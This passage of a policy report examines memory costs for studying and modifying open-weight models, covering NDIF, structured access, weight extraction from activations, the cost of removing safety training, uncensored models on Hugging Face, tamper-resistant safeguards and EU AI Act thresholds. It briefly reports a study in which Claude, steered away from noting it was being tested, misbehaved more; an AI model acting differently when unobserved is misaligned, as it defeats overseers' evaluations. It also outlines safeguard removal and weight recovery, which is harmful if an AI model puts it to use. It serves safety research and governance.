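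Running the experiment where the model is hosted also avoids slow transfers. Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. To change an activation, a Petals user has to download it, alter it and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF over a connection that carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, transferring the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B at one layer takes more than half a second each way for 2,048 tokens, and downloading it from all 80 layers takes 45 seconds. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

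In a comparison between the remote service NDIF and loading a model on a reserved machine, NDIF added a roughly constant network delay, while loading time grew with the size of the model. NDIF was faster overall for models of about three billion parameters or more.

### A European trial

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the same software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. From May 12 to June 25, 2025, 16 researchers from seven European countries used a server with eight RTX A6000 cards of 48 GB each. The team chose them from 29 applicants, partly by whether their experiments would fit on the machine.

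The server had 384 GB of memory across eight 48 GB cards, but much of it went unused. The software could not place two models on the same card, so the three main models took up all eight. A 70-billion-parameter model occupied five cards, an 8-billion-parameter model two, and GPT-2 Small one. At 16 bits, their weights add up to 157 GB, or 41% of the memory. GPT-2 Small needs only a quarter of a gigabyte but took up a whole card. Putting the two smaller models on one card would have freed two cards.

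At its busiest, the server received just over 700 requests in a day, or about one every two minutes. Most experiments on short prompts take seconds, so the same hardware could probably have served many more people. Crashes were a bigger problem than heavy demand. The models sometimes froze, and those spread over several cards occasionally failed when the software accessed their weights.

The most popular methods were activation patching and the logit lens, neither of which needs much extra memory. Participants complained that activations were slow to download. They could partly avoid this by processing more of the data on the server, for example by requesting only the top few tokens at each position instead of scores for the full vocabulary.

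Participants rated the service's ease of use 4.2 out of 5 on average. They had applied for free access and the organisers had selected them for their motivation, so a typical newcomer might find it harder.

The team also tried to run the service on a university supercomputer with eight AMD MI300X accelerators, which have 1.5 TB of memory between them. After adapting the software to AMD's chips, they got Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, running there. The larger difficulty was that supercomputers give each user a machine for a fixed period, whereas a shared service has to stay on all the time to keep the model loaded. The supercomputer also barred the Docker containers that NDIF normally runs in, so the team had to rebuild part of the system.

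This matters for public computing grants because many of them provide supercomputer time. These grants work well for planned jobs with a clear end, such as collecting activations or fine-tuning a model, but less well for exploratory work, in which a researcher tries something for a few seconds, thinks about the result and tries something else.

### Other ways to share the memory

Remote fine-tuning services also keep one set of weights in memory for many people. Thinking Machines' Tinker, which opened in late 2025, trains low-rank adapters on the company's own machines. Each user of such a service adds only an adapter's training state, which takes a few gigabytes for Llama 3.1 70B, plus activations while a batch is running. Users control the data and the training procedure and can keep the adapter. They usually can't see the activations, so studying what the training changed inside the model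 requires a second service or a separate machine.

Browser tools such as Neuronpedia require no accelerator memory or programming from the user, but they offer only the models and analyses that someone has prepared. The table shows what each route allows for an open-weight model.

| Route | Activations and steering | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tools | prepared analyses | no | no | few models |
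| NDIF | yes | small ones | no | hosted models only, with a queue |
| Remote fine-tuning | rarely | yes | no | little view of the internals |
| Public computing grant | yes | yes | if the grant is large enough | application, fixed time slots |
| Rented GPUs | yes | yes | yes | price, especially of idle time |

NDIF's code is free, so a university that already owns a suitable server can set up its own shared service for the models it wants to study. Ansbach's trial suggests that a small team can do this, although keeping the service reliable takes continuing work.

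### Closed models

More memory doesn't help with closed models, because their developers don't release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of their system.

Research on evaluation awareness shows the same difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic steered the model against saying it was being tested, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The steering vectors for this kind of experiment probably take a few megabytes at most, but nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment. AISI repeated the procedure on GLM-5, which could test whether the method is sound but not whether Anthropic's conclusion about Claude is correct.

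For this reason, researchers often choose a model based on what its developer allows. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a guide to investigating misbehaviour in models, uses open models throughout because closed models' interfaces permit fewer methods. AISI also says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

Structured access is a proposed compromise in which the developer keeps the weights but lets outsiders use the model in controlled ways that go beyond reading its answers. Toby Shevlane set out the general idea in 2022, and Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager argued in 2023 that research needs interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could run NDIF's software on closed models and encourage them to do so.

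The extra memory for probes and steering vectors would be negligible, since a company already has the model loaded for its customers. The more serious objection is that activations can give away the weights. If a service returned both the input x and the output y = Wx of a weight matrix for many tokens, a user could place the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, do the same with the outputs to form Y, and solve for the weights:

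W = Y X⁻¹

Recovering a matrix with 8,192 columns takes 8,192 tokens with linearly independent inputs, so one long prompt could be enough. Rounding would make the result slightly inaccurate, and more tokens would reduce the error. A similar method has worked even through a commercial interface. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token scores from two older OpenAI models to recover their output matrices, up to a change of coordinates.

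A developer can restrict what the service returns. For example, it could return a probe's score, which is one number per token, instead of the whole activation. The developer would also need to limit the number of probes, because the scores of 8,192 different probes determine the activation completely. Each restriction rules out some research. With only a few probes per layer, researchers could not train a sparse autoencoder, which needs full activations.

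Steering experiments can work under much tighter restrictions. An outsider could supply two sets of sentences and choose a steering strength. The developer's software would then compute the steering vector, apply it, and return only the model's text. This would let AISI try the bookshelf sentences on Claude itself without receiving any activations.

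## Do memory requirements hold back unauthorised modification of open-weight models?

Safety researchers can rent a server to work on a large model, and so can people with other aims. Unauthorised modification can mean changing a released model in a way its licence forbids, or changing it so that its safeguards become weaker. Llama 3.1's licence comes with a list of prohibited uses. For Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, the European Open Source AI Index lists a "Modified MIT License", which allows almost any change and mainly adds a requirement that very large commercial services display the model's name. Removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards would therefore not in itself break its licence, so this section is mostly about weakened safeguards, whatever the licence permits.

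Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out without modifying it. Memory requirements can only protect safeguards that training has built into the weights, such as the tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

### The case for size as a barrier

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

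Hardware prices support the view that memory requirements hold back unauthorised modification. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of buying GPUs to run two large models of the time. The GPUs would cost at least $200,000 for Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits per weight and $300,000 at 16 bits, and $256,000 for DeepSeek V3, excluding the servers around them. Kimi K2.6 needs eight H200s, the same as DeepSeek V3. NVIDIA lists only data-centre GPUs, the H100 and H200, as supported hardware for Kimi K2.5.

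Memory is a much larger obstacle to full retraining. Kimi K2's training state of 16.6 TB would fill 118 H200s, which cost $3.8 million at the price Solaiman and colleagues used. Their figure of 3.25 TB for fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B works out to eight bytes per parameter. The usual sixteen bytes would require 6.5 TB, so if anything they understate the obstacle.

The memory barrier is also highest for the models whose modification could do the most damage. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capabilities more when the model is larger. A small model without safeguards may produce offensive text but little dangerous information, whereas a very large one could be of real help to an attacker.

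### What it costs to get past it

Someone who needs the machine for an afternoon can rent it, so the purchase price matters little. At $4 per GPU-hour, eight H200s rent for $32 an hour, and the $256,000 purchase price would cover 8,000 hours, or about eleven months of continuous use. Solaiman and colleagues also note that renting is often more accessible.

Modifying a model does not require full retraining. Methods that train a small set of added weights take little more memory than running the model, so a machine that can serve Kimi K2.6 can usually also modify it. The evidence on cost is clear, though it predates the current models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper,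 O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think that even a model built to resist modification might be modified within minutes, using tens of dollars' worth of computing.

Those figures don't grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Kimi K2 does less arithmetic per token than the Llama model, so its size mostly raises the hourly rent. Training software for mixture-of-experts models is less efficient and harder to set up, which raises the real cost further, but probably not by enough to stop a determined group.

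Tse and colleagues divide potential modifiers into four tiers: ordinary users, who run what they download; skilled developers with a single server; professional teams that can do full fine-tuning; and actors with resources close to those of a model developer. Memory does not separate these tiers sharply, because a single server can now hold even the largest open models. Forkast puts the download of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 TB, and a server with eight B300s has 2.3 TB of accelerator memory.

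Lack of expertise probably stops more people than lack of memory. Getting a trillion-parameter model to train at all on rented hardware takes skills that few hobbyists have, and most of the people who have them are doing legitimate work. But the task requires less skill as software improves, and better tools for safety researchers usually help everyone else too.

A barrier based on size also weakens as small models get better. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scores about 69% on MMLU and takes 138 GB in 16 bits. Qwen3-4B, from April 2025, scores about the same and takes 8 GB. MMLU is a poor measure of dangerous capability, and developers may have trained newer models on similar questions, so the seventeenfold drop in memory surely overstates the progress. But a capability that needs a server this year may fit on a desktop computer a few years later, and no rule about model size can prevent that.

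### Modifying a model and using the result

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one instead of making it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to run. The memory needed to modify a model therefore limits how many people can produce altered copies, but users need only enough memory to run them.

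Running a model can take far less memory than fully fine-tuning it. For Llama 3.1 70B, running a 4-bit copy takes about one twenty-sixth as much. A 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 GB, which most recent laptops can hold.

Public repositories show that this division of labour is common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models altered to stop refusing requests and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates. It kept 12,360 repositories, as follows:

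| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges of several models | 547 | 4% |
| Harmful datasets | 178 | 1% |

Compressed copies outnumber the original modified models by more than two to one, and their main purpose is to let people with less memory run the models. The same study found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a modified model. Some of their users may not know that the model has been altered.

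An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The two studies used different search methods and inclusion criteria, so their similar totals don't mean that growth has stopped. The most downloaded model in the earlier list, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without safety training. The total therefore includes models that never had safeguards, and overestimates how many have had them removed.

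People routinely share modified versions of open models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two modifications removed from the original. Most of these modifications have nothing to do with safeguards, but they show that an altered model can easily be passed on several times.

Neither total shows whether memory requirements deter anyone. A better test would compare models of different sizes. If memory were a serious barrier, modified versions of trillion-parameter models would be rarer than other derivatives of the same models, such as translations or versions for particular professions. Counting modified models by size would not be enough, because large models have fewer derivatives of every kind.

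Memory still limits use of the largest models. Kimi K2.6 is already in 4 bits, so a modified copy could not be compressed much further without damaging it. People who download the copy avoid the work of modifying the model, but they still need about 595 GB of memory to run it at full speed. Someone could instead host the modified model and sell access over the internet, and its users would need no accelerator. However, a hosted service is easier to act against than a file because it has an operator, a server bill and usually a way of taking payments.

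### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If hardware doesn't stop modification, developers can try to make the weights harder to change. They have tried removing dangerous material from the data before training, and making the model resist further changes or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge afterwards.

Defences applied after training have a poor record. Papers proposing them often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the same defences, the best ones last several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One explanation is that these defences hide knowledge without deleting it, so a little further training restores it.

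Filtering the training data works better because it leaves no hidden knowledge to bring back. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which models that had never seen certain biological material withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such data curation among the research priorities for open-weight models.

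Filtering has also failed in some cases. OpenAI found that it made little difference in gpt-oss, the open-weight models the company released in August 2025. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which a model can learn from almost any text. It is also hard to apply to computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even when a subject has been filtered out of the training data, a model can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook chapter.

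Durable safeguards increase the time modification takes, but not the memory. Memory use depends on the model, the method and the amount of text processed at once, not on the number of training steps. On the $32-an-hour server, a safeguard that increased the time needed from one hour to ten would add $288 to the attacker's bill. To match the $3.8 million cost of the GPUs needed for full retraining, it would have to increase the time more than a hundred-thousandfold. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop people. Casper and colleagues say suitable training data could be a bottleneck, but that it is unclear how much of one.

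Developers could also confine selected capabilities to separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the public release. This would be the strongest protection, because nobody can reactivate weights they don't have. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

### Testing for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI modified the model to measure how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially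 advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters and fits on one 80 GB accelerator in its released 4-bit form. OpenAI could hardly rely on memory requirements to prevent people from modifying it, so the case for release had to depend on what a modified version could do. That is a sounder basis than memory requirements, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and its case for release applies only to models of that capability.

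Few developers have followed. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, one per developer. Six included at least a sentence on filtering data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of harmful modification, and none mentioned training to resist it. Developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't judge undocumented safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of such protections a key evidence gap.

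Independent testing is not yet standardised. According to *TamperBench* (2026), studies differ in their attacks, assumptions and measures, so nobody can compare their results. The paper's test suite applies nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

Governments have also begun to test large open models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model came out on July 16 and its weights were due by July 27. Eleven days is a short time to test a model that nobody can withdraw once its weights are released, especially if the test includes modifying it.

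### Do defenders face the same costs?

Testing a modified model takes the same memory as making one. Some people conclude that memory requirements hinder defenders at least as much as attackers, because a defender has to try many modifications while an attacker needs only one that works. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, since even one kind of modification can vary in its data, its length and many other settings.

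A rough calculation suggests that cost would be a bigger obstacle for outside testers than for attackers or developers. Suppose a tester tried TamperBench's nine kinds of modification on Kimi K2.6, with twenty settings each, and every run took an hour on an eight-GPU server. The 180 runs would take 1,440 GPU-hours and cost about $5,800. An attacker who succeeded at the first attempt would spend $32. For Moonshot AI, the cost of the tests would be trivial, because they would add less than 0.1% to the GPU-hours used to train Kimi K2. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about two million GPU-hours, assuming the same rate of 400 trillion operations per second as the earlier estimates.

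The cost of accelerator memory would be a much greater burden on an independent safety-testing group than on an attacker. The group would have to pay it again for every new model, because testing one model reveals little about the next, whereas an attacker can download a modification that someone else has made. Shared services such as NDIF don't solve the problem, because they don't allow full fine-tuning.

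Building safeguards can take much more memory than removing them. Training all the weights of a model like Kimi K2 to resist modification takes nearly 28 times as much memory as making a small change to the released version. Developers already have the hardware because they used it to train the model, but an outside group adding durable safeguards to another developer's model would not have it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

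Law could restrict modification where hardware doesn't. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on who counts as one. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the indicative criterion for such a change is using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

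If the original figure is unknown, other criteria apply. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives fixed thresholds of a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. It presents these as the general rule, but they make more sense as the fallback that WilmerHale mentions.

Training Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens took 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table compares the thresholds with what $200 buys at $4 per GPU-hour.

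| Amount of training | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 of computing | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 50 | $200 |
| A third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $93,000 |
| A third of Llama 3.1 70B's training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $5.9 million |
| A third of 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $9.3 million |

Weakening a model's safeguards for $200 would take far less compute than the thresholds, the lowest of which is more than 450 times that amount. The threshold that would apply to Llama 3.1 70B is almost 30,000 times the compute used in the $200 modification. The Commission could still argue that the change had significantly increased the model's systemic risk, since the thresholds are only indicative, but the small amount of compute would count against that argument. Other laws, including criminal law, apply regardless of the compute used.

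Lowering the threshold would not help much. To catch a $200 modification, it would have to cover almost everyone who adapts a model to a new language or a company's documents, because harmful and harmless changes take about the same amount of computation. The duties would also be a poor fit. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a modifier who becomes a provider has obligations only for the modification. For most models this means documentation, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy, which an anonymous uploader would simply ignore. (Modifying a model with systemic risk brings the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.)

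### Where rules could have more effect

Rental companies could watch for suspicious customers, but they would easily notice only full retraining of a very large model, which means renting more than a hundred GPUs at once. Someone who rents eight GPUs for an afternoon to modify a model looks like any other customer, including most of the safety researchers who depend on rented machines.

Hosting platforms are a more promising place to act, because most people obtain modified models there. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for all audiences. Requiring identification for certain downloads, or removing the most dangerous altered models, would make them harder to find, though people could still share copies elsewhere. Licence terms are a weak tool at this stage because, as Tse and colleagues note, derivatives are often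 uploaded without the original restrictions.

The developer has the most control before the weights are public. In 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely through its own servers. It made the weights downloadable only after safety evaluations. Each stage gave defenders time to prepare and left the company free to change its mind. Tse and colleagues also want developers to set lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, and to judge each model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into.

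Stricter rules would also keep open-weight models from the researchers, small companies and defenders who benefit from them. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor the risks. Open models have become much more capable since then, but the best still trail closed models by about a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That delay gives governments and developers a chance to see the effects of a capability in a closed model, where the company can still withdraw it, before it appears in a model anyone can download.
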